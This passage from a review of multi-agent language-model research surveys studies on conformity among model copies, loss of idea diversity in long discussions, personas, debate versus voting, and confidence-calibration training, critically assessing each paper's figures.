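Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, found that frontier models conform to a manufactured consensus. They asked a model the same question many times and compared the distribution of its answers before and after showing it the consensus. A single changed answer could be due to random sampling, but a shift in the whole distribution is harder to explain that way.

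### Hiding who wrote each answer

If a copy reacts differently to the same answer depending on who gave it, it isn't judging the answer on its merits alone. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested for this with panels of five copies in which each copy read one peer's reply. They measured how often a copy that disagreed with its peer adopted the peer's answer, which they call conformity, and how often it kept its own, which they call obstinacy.

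Their explanation extends the tally model from *Debate or Vote* by allowing a peer's answer and the copy's own answer to carry different weights. Let $\alpha_{\text{peer}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{own}}$ be the copy's existing support for the two answers, $w_{\text{peer}}$ and $w_{\text{own}}$ the weights it gives them, and *S* the new total of its tally. The difference between conformity and obstinacy is then

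$$\Delta=\frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}}-\alpha_{\text{own}})+(w_{\text{peer}}-w_{\text{own}})}{S}$$

The first bracket averages zero between identical copies because either copy could have drawn either answer. A consistent difference between the two rates must therefore come from the weights.

Choi and colleagues removed that difference by showing each copy both replies in random order without saying which was its own. With labels, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer to professional medicine questions 80 percent of the time and kept its own 19 percent. Without labels, the rates were 51 and 49 percent. Labels shifted copies toward the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. In further tests, the effect grew in the second round, but for Qwen2.5-7B it was smaller when four peers disagreed with a copy than when one did.

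This appears to conflict with the finding by Batra and colleagues that copies favour text labelled as their own. The order of the replies may explain the difference. In Choi and colleagues' ordinary prompt, the peer's reply always came after the copy's own, while the anonymous prompt shuffled them. Removing the labels therefore also removed any advantage of coming last. Batra and colleagues separated the effects of label and position, so their result is better evidence about the label.

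Anonymity mainly reduced harmful changes. On the medical questions, copies of Qwen2.5-32B abandoned right answers for wrong ones 64.3 percent less often, and corrected wrong answers only 14.9 percent less often. But accuracy across the benchmarks barely changed. Choi and colleagues argue that treating answers equally gives no general reason to expect more right ones. Fewer harmful changes should still help when copies disagree, but disagreements may have been too rare to affect the overall score.

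### The size and identity of the majority

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) varied how many agents agreed with one another, after earlier discussions in which those agents had been right or wrong. In one set-up, Llama3-70B's conformity fell from 69.9 to 32.6 percent when the largest agreeing group shrank from six agents to three. In another, Qwen2-72B's conformity rose from 30.0 to 39.9 percent when the group shrank from six to five, so one dissenter doesn't reliably make it easier for a model to disagree.

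People respond more predictably to a dissenter. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants judged the length of lines after hearing a group give an obviously wrong answer. They gave the group's answer about 32 percent of the time when the group was unanimous, but only 5.5 percent when one other person gave the right answer.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a similar test on 12 open models, using seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3 percent of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.7 percent when the peers were labeled as members of the model's own group, and 7.6 percent when they were labeled as members of another group. Adding a peer from the model's own group who gave the right answer barely changed the own-group rate, which was then 16.4 percent.

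Some of the groups were called Blue and Green, so the models had no good reason to follow one more than the other. Labels that name a model's family do carry information, but they should lead a model to give less weight to agreement from its own family, because models from the same family are more likely to share a mistake. Ten of the 12 models instead conformed more to a wrong majority from their own family than to an unlabelled one, although the average increase was not statistically significant.

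Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut their conformity to an unlabelled majority from 13.3 to 6.7 percent. It also removed most of the effect of group labels. Some conformity in experiments that ask only for an answer may therefore occur because the model doesn't work through the question first.

### What remains after an agent yields

An agent can state the majority's answer without giving up the reasoning behind its own. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looks for this in the model's internal activity, using questions that require an intermediate fact, which the paper calls the bridge. For example, to name the capital of the country where someone was born, a model first has to identify the country. The paper calls an agent a "silent dissenter" if it adopts the majority's answer while still representing its original bridge.

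Looking for the agent's original answer in the internal readout wouldn't be a reliable test. In a check with 1,000 cases, a coordinator told the agent which letter to report, regardless of its own answer. The readout never ranked the agent's own letter first, even though the researchers knew it differed from the reported letter.

The researchers fixed their hypotheses and the layers to examine before collecting the test data, and they found that some agents that had yielded still represented their original bridge. They caution that representing a premise doesn't show that an agent believes it. Even so, a unanimous final round may include agents that never replaced the premise behind their first answer, so counting every switch as successful persuasion would overstate how much the panel agrees.

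## How ideas narrow in open-ended discussion

When copies conform on a factual question, researchers can use an answer key to check whether they gave up a right answer or a wrong one. They can't do this for an open-ended question, such as how a city should reduce traffic, because it has no single right answer. They instead measure semantic diversity, which is how much the copies' suggestions differ in content. It is high if ten copies suggest ten different measures and low if all ten suggest the same congestion charge.

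Researchers measure variety within a discussion by comparing the agents' texts with one another, or with what the same agents wrote at the start. This matters to someone who wants one panel to consider many options. Researchers also measure variety across discussions by giving the same prompt to several panels that never see each other's work and comparing the results, which matters to someone who reruns a panel hoping for new ideas.

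### Counting distinct texts

The Vendi score estimates how many distinct texts a set contains. It is the same calculation as *K\**, which Yang and colleagues used to estimate how many separate lines of reasoning a panel had.

Suppose a panel produces three traffic proposals. Two are identical, and the third has a cosine similarity of 0 with both. The matrix of similarities, divided by the number of texts, is

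$$\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the score is

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{1}{3}\right)\approx 1.89$$

The set counts as slightly fewer than two proposals because one idea takes up two thirds of it. Some papers divide the score by the number of texts, which gives 0.63 here.

Texts on the same subject always overlap, so real scores are low. Five texts score about 2.4 if every pair has a similarity of 0.7, and about 1.5 if the similarity is 0.9. Scores also depend on the embedding model and on the number and length of the texts, so scores from different papers aren't directly comparable.

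### A thousand rounds without a topic

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds with no task. The prompt said that each copy existed in an infinite space without rules and could do whatever it wanted. The copies received the recent conversation and excerpts from their earlier exchanges. The researchers ran three conversations with each of five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

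The researchers computed one embedding for every ten rounds of text and measured its cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from the first ten rounds. The distance rose early and then levelled off, averaging 0.192 over the last 500 rounds. Meanwhile, the copies kept using new words, and by round 500 the average conversation contained 3,572 different words.

That growth in vocabulary is weaker evidence of novelty than it seems, because any long text keeps adding rare words, even without new ideas. Kong and colleagues calculated that drawing words at random, with the same overall frequencies, would have produced 3,382 different words by that point.

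Two measures test for narrowing more directly than distance from the start, which can stay constant while a conversation covers a wide range of subjects. The Vendi score of short passages, divided by the number of passages, fell from 0.716 in the first third of the conversations to 0.696 in the last third. In a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, the conversations covered the equivalent of 2.4 topics per ten rounds in the first hundred rounds and 1.6 in the last hundred. The conversations covered a narrow range of subjects to begin with and narrowed somewhat further, so "collapse" is a strong word for these changes.

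The distance of 0.192 is also hard to interpret, because long texts average out differences between individual remarks. Single remarks that the topic model assigned to the same topic were 0.412 apart on average. To check that the distances between ten-round stretches reflect meaning, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rate the similarity of 200 pairs without seeing the distances. The ratings correlated with distance at −0.86 and −0.72, so stretches that were further apart tended to differ more in meaning. But the raters were also language models, and may miss some of the same differences that the embedding misses.

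### Copies compared with strangers on Reddit

Kong and colleagues also compared the copies with people. They took six open questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit and gave each to panels of three copies of the same model, repeating this with four models. They then compared 20,000 tokens of each panel's discussion with 20,000 tokens of Reddit comments on the same question.

The Reddit comments ended up further from their starting point than the copies did, at an average distance of 0.507 compared with 0.367. They were also more varied at any given time. By the Vendi score, twenty consecutive passages of Reddit comments counted as about eleven distinct ones, and twenty passages from the copies counted as about five. GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest of the four models, had the lowest score, 3.6.

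Part of this gap comes from the format. A Reddit thread has many contributors, and adjusting for their number reduced the gap in the normalised Vendi score from 0.313 to 0.225. Reddit comments also differ greatly in length from the copies' messages. In a separate comparison with 2,000 threads, adjusting for length reduced the gap in distance by a quarter to just over a third.

The remaining gap is plausible, since strangers on Reddit have different jobs, homes and memories, while copies of a model share the same training. But a forum thread is a demanding standard because people can join and leave. Three people who had to talk only to each other for 20,000 tokens might also start to repeat themselves.

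### Thirteen attempts to widen the conversation

Raising the temperature is the obvious way to make copies less repetitive. The table shows Kong and colleagues' results for 200-round conversations at the two temperature extremes.

| Model and measure | Temperature 0 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4: distance from the start | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Phi-4: distance between conversations | 0.45 | 0.02 |
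| GPT-4-mini: distance from the start | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4-mini: distance between conversations | 0.27 | 0.04 |

Phi-4 used about 36 times as many different words at the higher temperature, and GPT-4-mini 21 times as many. Much of this text was gibberish containing fragments of code and several languages, and different stretches of gibberish apparently have similar embeddings. Conversations generally moved furthest from their starting points at temperatures between the extremes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a moderate increase in temperature narrows a conversation.

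The other twelve interventions ranged from changing simple settings to retraining. The researchers allowed longer replies, removed the long-term memory, told the copies not to repeat themselves, and gave them the biographies of three scholars as personas. They also used models with fewer safety restrictions, changed the number of agents, and inserted random material every thirty rounds. None of the thirteen interventions reliably made the conversation more varied while keeping it coherent.

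One intervention did make separate conversations more different from each other. It involved training a small Qwen model with rewards for writing text that differed from what it and the other copies had already written. Each conversation then settled into repeating its own nonsense, so the conversations were very different but didn't contain more ideas.

These failures are numerous but not conclusive. Most conditions had only three conversations per model. At that sample size, the standard error of the distance between conversations averaged 0.066, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The researchers also tried only one or a few versions of each method. Some prompts increased diversity for individual models, but not consistently.

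Mixing model families was also one of the thirteen. In three runs of 200 rounds each, a GPT-4-mini agent, a DeepSeek-V3 agent and a Phi-4 agent talked with no reliable gain in diversity. This tested only one combination of older models and did not include GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5.

A classifier could still tell which model's copies were talking. Over 1,000 rounds, it chose among five models and gave the correct one an average probability of 0.97 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.2 for guessing. Running a separate panel for each model family and pooling the ideas might preserve more variety than putting the families in one conversation, although the classifier may have relied partly on style.

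### One model talking to itself

The exchange between copies may not be what causes the narrowing. Kong and colleagues removed the other agents from the prompt and let a single instance continue from its own earlier text. The text's distance from its starting point showed the same early rise and later slowdown, which is evidence against conformity as the explanation.

In another intervention, the researchers altered the internal activity of Llama-3-8B to make it less likely to agree. This cut its measured bias towards compliance by 58 percent, but its conversations converged as before.

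They suggest that the cause is feedback from the model's own text. Each reply becomes part of the next prompt, so a phrase that has already been used often is more likely to appear again. When they replayed conversations through Llama-3-8B, they found internal components that locate an earlier occurrence of a sequence and promote whatever followed it. In 61 percent of 759 such events, the repeated continuation was the model's top prediction. This explains how repetition can build up in one small model, but it doesn't show whether the same process causes the narrowing in GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5.

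Unlike these conversations, a debate about traffic would have a goal, and often outside information. An agent that reads a new traffic survey halfway through has a reason to change the subject. The only outside material added during these experiments was random noise, from which the agents could learn nothing.

### Wider within a session, narrower across sessions

Discussions with a task don't always narrow as they go on. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had panels discuss research topics and write proposals, mostly using DeepSeek-V3. For each way of organising a panel, they ran 50 sessions on each of 20 topics. As a session went on, the panel's average position moved less and less, but its ideas spread out around it.

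Across sessions, the variety of the proposals depended heavily on how the panel was organised. Panels of early-career researcher personas with no one in charge had a Vendi score, a measure of variety, of 8.08, while panels of experts from different fields scored 4.65. A language model judge rated the experts' proposals slightly higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88. Expanding a panel from three agents to seven raised the Vendi score only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

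Chen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the combination of expertise and hierarchy. When they put all personas on an equal footing, the senior researcher personas produced more varied proposals than the junior ones, so seniority alone can't explain the narrowing. Their "collapse" across sessions is mainly a difference between ways of organising panels, rather than a decline over time in one pool of ideas.

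Ideas can spread within sessions while the pool of ideas across sessions shrinks. In a made-up example, four panels of three copies discuss traffic, and A, B, C and D stand for four unrelated ideas.

| Stage | The four panels' ideas | Vendi score within each panel | Vendi score of all twelve texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | AAA, BBB, CCC, DDD | 1 | 4 |
| End | ABC, ABC, ABC, ABC | 3 | 3 |

Every panel now considers three ideas instead of one, but idea D has disappeared, and another panel would probably produce A, B and C again. Someone who watched only one discussion would think it had succeeded.

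The study also tested panels that mixed DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The ranking of the ways of organising a panel remained stable in these mixed panels, which suggests that organisation still matters when the models differ. This result doesn't show whether mixed panels produce more varied proposals than panels of copies.

### Debate and voting on creative tasks

*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate directly with a form of voting. Five agents each wrote a response. In the debate condition, they then read each other's responses and revised twice. A plain vote doesn't work for essays, so a model picked the best response in both conditions. For single-model panels, this was a copy of the model the agents used.

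The tasks were proposing a scientific idea from a keyword, writing an argumentative essay, solving a practical problem with household objects, and creative writing. A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, rated quality out of 100. To measure diversity across discussions, the researchers repeated each task and calculated the Vendi score of five final responses at a time, which gives a maximum score of 5.

| Panel and task | Quality: vote | Quality: debate | Diversity: vote | Diversity: debate |
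|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science ideas | 67.2 | 74.0 | 2.58 | 2.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, essays | 74.2 | 80.6 | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, household problems | 66.9 | 76.3 | 1.52 | 1.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, creative writing | 76.5 | 80.2 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Gemma-3-12B, science ideas | 76.3 | 82.5 | 2.66 | 2.44 |
| Gemma-3-12B, essays | 82.4 | 84.9 | 1.72 | 1.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B, household problems | 77.4 | 81.1 | 1.66 | 1.60 |
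| Gemma-3-12B, creative writing | 80.9 | 84.3 | 2.61 | 2.58 |
| Five families, science ideas | 79.2 | 85.6 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| Five families, household problems | 78.8 | 84.1 | 2.89 | 2.63 |

Debate raised quality in every row and lowered diversity in all but one. Most of the drops in diversity are small. For Gemma's science ideas, diversity fell from 2.66 to 2.44, as much as it would if the similarity of every pair of responses rose from about 0.65 to 0.70. Two other models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-32B, also had lower diversity with debate on all four tasks, which makes the direction of the effect more convincing than its size.

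The quality gain is larger, but the exchange may not be responsible for all of it. Debate used sixteen model calls per task, compared with six for the vote. Its revision prompt also included instructions to filter out clichés and write something "highly original". A fairer comparison would be to have five copies revise alone with the same instructions, then pick the best result. A single copy that revised its own work scored lower than debate on all eight tasks with Qwen3-8B and Gemma, but that method didn't provide five final responses to choose from.

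Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof that losing diversity within sessions necessarily reduces diversity across them. The starting row of the traffic example is a counterexample, because each panel is unanimous but the four panels have four different ideas. The proof shows that each session has a narrower choice of final responses, but not that separate sessions will settle on the same one. In their experiments, the two kinds of diversity fall together, which is evidence that they tend to do so but doesn't show that they must.

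The panel with five families contained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-3-7B. Its final responses were more varied than those of the Qwen and Gemma copies, even after debate. This is the best evidence among the three studies that mixing families adds variety. But the study has no separate baselines for three of the five models, and one of them may write more varied responses on its own than Qwen or Gemma. The final response can also come from a different family each time, so some of the measured variety may be differences in style. Debate still removed some of the variety, so different training didn't stop the agents from converging.

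### Giving each copy a way of thinking

To preserve variety, Nguyen and colleagues gave each copy a lasting instruction to think in one way: analytically, emotionally, critically, practically or by analogy. Each copy then read only the two responses least similar to its own. With Qwen3-8B, this raised diversity from 2.47 to 3.04 on science ideas and from 1.47 to 2.24 on essays. Quality stayed about the same on most tasks but fell from 74.0 to 71.5 on science ideas.

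The instructions seem to matter more than which responses the copies read. When copies with these instructions read two random responses instead of the two least similar ones, diversity on science ideas was still 2.88. Ordinary professional personas, such as an economist and a doctor, raised it only to 2.58, the same score as the vote.

Some of the added variety was useless. One panel, asked how to carry an antique lamp that wouldn't fit in a backpack, replied that the lamp was "not too big" but "too valuable", and never explained how to carry it. Another answered a request for a haiku with an essay about haiku. Such responses increase the Vendi score because they differ from the others.

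People who compared the method with ordinary debate still found it more diverse on 35 of 40 tasks. They preferred its quality nine times and that of ordinary debate ten times, and called the rest ties. In this small test, readers could see most of the variety, and it didn't obviously lower quality.

### When narrowing is an improvement

A panel becomes less diverse when it drops an idea, whether the idea was bad or was good but shared by few members. When copies of Qwen3-8B held an ordinary debate, increasing the rounds of revision from one to five raised the quality of their science ideas from 69.9 to 78.0 and lowered diversity from 2.54 to 2.38. Someone who needs one good idea would probably accept the lower diversity. Chen and colleagues consider low diversity appropriate for subjects such as physics and policy, and warn that forcing models to be more diverse could lead them to make things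 up.

Neither a quality rating of the final response nor a diversity score can show whether the panel discarded something worth keeping. A diversity score may also miss the difference that matters most. For example, two traffic plans that differ only in whether residents have to pay the congestion charge could have nearly identical embeddings, even though the residents would see them as opposites.

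## When exchange between copies does help

Copies of a model do correct one another's mistakes. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested debate with 23 open models of 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6 percent of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0 percent. Averaged over arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, one copy scored 80.4 percent and three copies debating for three rounds scored 84.4 percent. But a vote among nine copies, which used the same number of model calls as the debate, scored 84.8 percent.

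Debate did that well only after Ferreira and colleagues fixed a technical fault. A debate's transcript grows every round, and some reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens per reply. Once the transcript nearly filled the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once), the copies had no room to answer, and the scoring program counted their empty replies as wrong. With seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B, at least 93 percent of the final replies on several tasks were empty. The researchers reran the affected debates with a larger window, which cut debate's deficit against an equally large vote from 1.84 points to 0.06. Some of debate's poor results elsewhere may have the same cause.

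To get better results from debate among copies, researchers have given the copies personas, changed the rules for revising answers and trained models to debate. When one of these changes raises a panel's score, the copies may be making mistakes that are less alike or choosing better among the answers they already have. The higher score may also come simply from more attempts at the question.

### Personas that suit the task

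Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B different professions. The panel for GSM8K had a general assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer. The panel for professional medicine included a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer. An earlier method for selecting agents had picked these roles as the best for similar subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without personas.

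| Benchmark and panel | One copy | Vote | Debate of two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, no personas | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| Medicine, personas | 78.9 | 82.4 | 84.2 |
| GSM8K, no personas | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 |
| GSM8K, personas | 80.5 | 93.7 | 80.3 |

In medicine, the debate with personas scored 4.8 points higher than the plain vote without them, or 13 more questions out of 272. Adding personas to the vote accounted for eight of the 13, and the exchange added the other five. The average copy was hardly more accurate with a persona than without one, so the personas may have helped by making the copies' mistakes less alike. Those different mistakes would be new perspectives in one sense, but the gain of eight questions could also be due to chance.

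On GSM8K, personas lowered the average copy's accuracy by nearly seven points. Voting offset almost all of this loss, but debate did not. The best of the nine debate settings with personas reached 89.0 percent, well below the vote's accuracy.

### Personas that don't suit the task

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether more varied personas help more. They wrote fifty unconventional personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, and ranked all 19,600 possible teams of three by how different the personas were. They measured this with the determinant of the matrix of cosine similarities between the persona descriptions, using each model's own embeddings. The determinant is 1 if the three embeddings are at right angles and 0 if any two are identical. It is 0.5 if every pair has a similarity of 0.5, and 0.028 if every pair has a similarity of 0.9.

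They then ran debates with eleven teams per model, ranging from the most similar personas to the most different. The table shows the average scores of the 23 models. The scores for the most similar personas were calculated from the reported drops.

| Benchmark | Vote of nine, no personas | Debate, no personas | Debate, most similar personas | Debate, most different personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
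| GSM8K | 91.0 | 91.2 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | 76.8 | 76.5 | 72.3 | 75.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.6 | 78.3 | 71.0 | 73.9 |

Even the most varied personas lowered accuracy, and similar ones lowered it more. Ferreira and colleagues call this loss a persona tax. They suggest that playing any role takes up capacity that a small model needs for the question, and that varied roles at least spread the errors. The loss was smaller for more capable models, as this explanation predicts.

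However, the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of similarity from the effect of the roles themselves. The effects of individual personas differed by up to 21 points, so the content of a role matters a lot. The most similar teams also tended to include evaluators who each focus on a single metric. These roles may be bad for answering exam questions, whatever roles the other two copies have.

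More varied personas also didn't make the copies disagree more in their first answers. Across 92 combinations of model and task, the average correlation between the variety of the personas and the copies' disagreement was −0.01. A copy playing a Zen master and one playing a metric-obsessed evaluator seem to make much the same errors.

These results don't contradict the gain in medicine, because these debates used none of the ordinary professional roles. Larger models might also handle such debates better. With the most varied personas, Llama-4-Scout, the largest model tested, beat its own vote by 87 to 83 percent on MMLU and by 91 to 89 percent on CommonsenseQA. Each benchmark had a hundred questions, so the leads were four questions and two questions.

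Ferreira and colleagues also ran each copy at a different temperature, the easiest way to make copies differ. In votes of 9, 15 and 21 copies, this changed average accuracy by less than half a point, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

### When a persona gain isn't a new viewpoint

Yang and colleagues report much larger gains from personas. In a debate among eight agents on GSM8K, personas raised accuracy from 75.4 to 85.7 percent. The scores differ by multiples of about 0.8 points, which suggests a sample of 126 questions and 13 more correct answers with personas. But a vote among eight agents scored 90.5 percent without personas and 93.7 percent with them.

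These panels also don't seem to have been copies of one model. The agents came from a pool of three models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and the formal logic results in the same table are identical to results that the paper elsewhere labels as a mixture. The gain shows what personas add to a mixed panel.

For panels of copies with the best number of agents, personas raised the vote's average accuracy from 65.5 to 66.0 percent, and debate raised it to 66.1 percent. Formal logic was an exception. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for eight copies.

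| Model | Vote | Vote with personas | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 43.7 | 50.0 | 28.6 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.3 | 52.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.5 | 37.3 | 40.5 | 38.9 |

Personas improved voting for all three models. They also improved debate for Qwen and Llama, but debate with personas still did worse than voting without them. Those two models did best when the copies had personas and voted without an exchange. For Mistral, debate beat voting both with and without personas.

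The copies could have gained from having different personas or just from having a persona at all. A prompt that tells every copy to be a careful logician might work as well as eight different roles. Giving all eight copies the same useful persona would test this.

Comparisons without that control can be misleading, as results for a commercial model show. On formal logic, panels of GPT-5-mini scored between 0 and 6 percent without personas and between 35 and 55 percent with them. Guessing on these four-option questions would score about 25 percent. A capable model that scores zero is probably giving answers that the scoring program can't read. If so, the persona prompts mostly fixed the answer format, and we can learn almost nothing about viewpoints from the gain of about forty points.

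### Rules for keeping good answers

Copies in a debate often have the right answer and then give it up. Choi and colleagues estimated how much this lowers accuracy by running debates in which a copy that had given the right answer could no longer change it. After five rounds of sparse debate under this rule, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 83.6 percent over the seven benchmarks, compared with 71.6 percent for ordinary sparse debate and 76.9 percent for the plain vote.

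Nobody could use this rule in practice, because it requires the answer key. It also counts lucky guesses as correct. A copy guessing at random among four options in each round would be right at least once in six attempts 82 percent of the time, and the rule would then keep that answer. The score of 83.6 percent is therefore a generous estimate of what debate could score if it never lost a right answer.

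When there is no answer key, the copies' most common answer is the obvious substitute. Choi and colleagues tried two rules based on it. Under the conformist rule, a copy keeps its answer from the previous round if that answer matched the majority's. Under the follower rule, a copy has a 30 percent chance of adopting the majority's answer and otherwise writes a new one.

Both rules improved on ordinary debate. In five-round debates where every copy read every reply, Qwen scored 67 percent on arithmetic with ordinary debate, 89 percent with the conformist rule and 90 percent with the follower rule. The plain vote scored 99 percent, and neither rule matched its average across all benchmarks.

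We should expect this from rules that protect the majority's answer. They undo harm from the exchange by making the debate more like a vote, so they can't do much better than a vote.

### Starting from different answers

A debate is more likely to reach the right answer if at least one copy starts with it. Zhu and colleagues therefore sampled ten first answers and picked five to start the debate, with as many distinct answers as possible. If six of the ten samples are 246 and the other four are 236, 408, 315 and 282, each of the five copies starts with a different answer.

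That selection discards useful information. 246 would have won a vote among the ten samples by a wide margin, but the five selected copies each give a different answer. To do better than the vote, they have to recognise the right answer from the reasoning behind it. The method therefore helps most when the right answer is rare and easy to check.

Zhu and colleagues tested it with five copies of Qwen-2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B over five rounds. The share of questions with at least one correct starting answer rose from 79 to 91 percent for Qwen and from 74 to 90 percent for Llama. The Qwen panels averaged only 0.16 more distinct answers per question, so about three quarters of the additional answers must have been right, which is surprisingly high for answers that five ordinary samples tended to miss.

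The debates turned few of these extra right answers into a better final score. On the full MMLU, Qwen scored 72.7 percent with ordinary debate, 74.3 with varied starting answers and 76.4 with a plain vote. Llama's scores, in the same order, were 68.0, 68.7 and 71.1. Debate with varied starting answers beat the vote on several smaller benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA, where Qwen scored 83.6 percent against the vote's 80.8. But it used ten first answers, while the vote was defined over only five.

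Zhu and colleagues also used 26,624 questions to test whether debate helps more when first answers naturally vary more. The correlation was 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama. Both are statistically significant because the sample is so large, but variety explains only about half a percent of the variation in Qwen's gains and far less of Llama's. The correlations may be weak because counting distinct answers gives a useful minority answer the same weight as a silly mistake.

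### Teaching copies to report their confidence

Copies could choose better among conflicting answers if the right ones came with higher confidence. Untrained models tend to report high confidence in wrong answers too, so Zhu and colleagues trained the two models to report it more accurately. Each copy gave its answer a score from 0 to 10, which the researchers converted to a number *w* between 0 and 1. With *z* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the confidence score was proportional to

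$$z\log w+(1-z)\log(1-w)$$

This formula penalizes overconfidence. Suppose a copy is right 60 percent of the time. If it always reports a confidence of 0.9, its average score is about −0.98. If it always reports 0.6, the average is about −0.67, the highest possible at that accuracy. The training also rewarded right answers given after copies had read one another's answers and scores, to teach them to use the scores.

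The paper gives results for six benchmarks. Their averages, with MMLU counted once, are as follows.

| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Varied answers and trained confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Varied answers, trained without the confidence reward | 74.0 | 70.0 |

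Trained confidence beat the vote by a little over one point for Qwen and about two and a half for Llama. Some of the largest gains came on the two benchmarks left out of training. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama scored 35.2 percent with trained confidence and 29.0 percent with the vote.

The last two rows both use varied starting answers, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the confidence reward from the rest of the training. The reward added two points for Qwen and less than one for Llama. It improved both models' scores on every benchmark, except that Llama's GSM8K score stayed about the same.

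The comparison with the vote has a more serious gap, because the vote in the table appears to come from the untrained model, and training can make a model better at answering on its own. Comparing the trained debate with a vote among the trained model's first answers would show how much the exchange adds. Zhu and colleagues started one trained debate from the untrained Qwen model's first answers, and the copies corrected more errors and kept more right answers than in an ordinary debate. This is good evidence that training improved how the copies revise, but it doesn't show by how much the revision beats a vote.

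Even if all of the gain comes from revision, it comes from better selection among existing ideas. The other copies can use a confidence score to judge which of those ideas deserves more weight, but the score adds no new idea to the panel.

### Training copies to compare solutions

*Learning from Self-Debate* compares debate with voting, using the same trained model for both. The confidence experiment lacks this comparison.

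1. The model answers a maths problem eight times, and a program checks the answers.
2. The program picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common.
3. The model reads both in random order and answers the problem again, several times.
4. The training rewards right answers from both stages.

The random order matters because the most common answer is usually more likely to be right. If it always came first, the model could learn to pick the first solution without checking either.

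The researchers trained three Qwen models this way and compared them with the same models trained only to solve problems alone. They tested panels of five copies on MATH500 (competition maths) and on contest problems from AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. In the debates, each copy read all the first answers and revised once. The last column shows a vote over 32 samples per contest problem and four per MATH500 problem. All figures are average percentages of correct answers.

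| Model and training | Vote of five | Debate | Larger vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, alone | 32.8 | 33.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, with debate | 34.1 | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, alone | 52.8 | 52.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, with debate | 54.2 | 57.7 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, alone | 54.2 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, with debate | 56.7 | 61.6 | 65.0 |

The exchange hardly changed the average score without debate training, but with training it added 1.7 points for the smallest model, 3.5 for the middle one and 4.9 for the largest. This is the clearest gain from exchange between copies in any of these experiments, because the debate and the vote start from the same model's first answers. AIME has only thirty problems a year, so the results for single contests are unreliable, but the average rose for all three models.

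The debate used ten model calls, though, and the vote used five. In every row, the larger vote, with 32 samples, scored higher than the debate. Whether that comparison is fair depends on how one measures compute. Each of the five copies writes two replies, but it also reads the other four copies' solutions before revising. If tokens read and written count equally, a debate with short questions and long solutions uses nearly as many tokens as thirty independent samples, which is about the same as the vote of 32. If only written tokens count, the vote of 32 uses about three times as many as the debate. A vote of ten would match the debate in written tokens, but the paper's main results don't include one.

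The debate-trained models also received more training. The two larger ones were trained on eight first answers and eight second-stage answers per problem, while the models trained alone had only the eight first answers. The extra training may explain why the debate-trained models' votes also improved, but it is less likely to explain why they gained more from the exchange itself.

The paper's theory predicts that the benefit of debate fades quickly. It extends the tally model from *Debate or Vote* by letting each copy add support based on its own check of the solutions. If that check gives the right answer δ more units than the copy's current belief would, one round raises the expected belief by

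$$\frac{\delta}{S+C}$$

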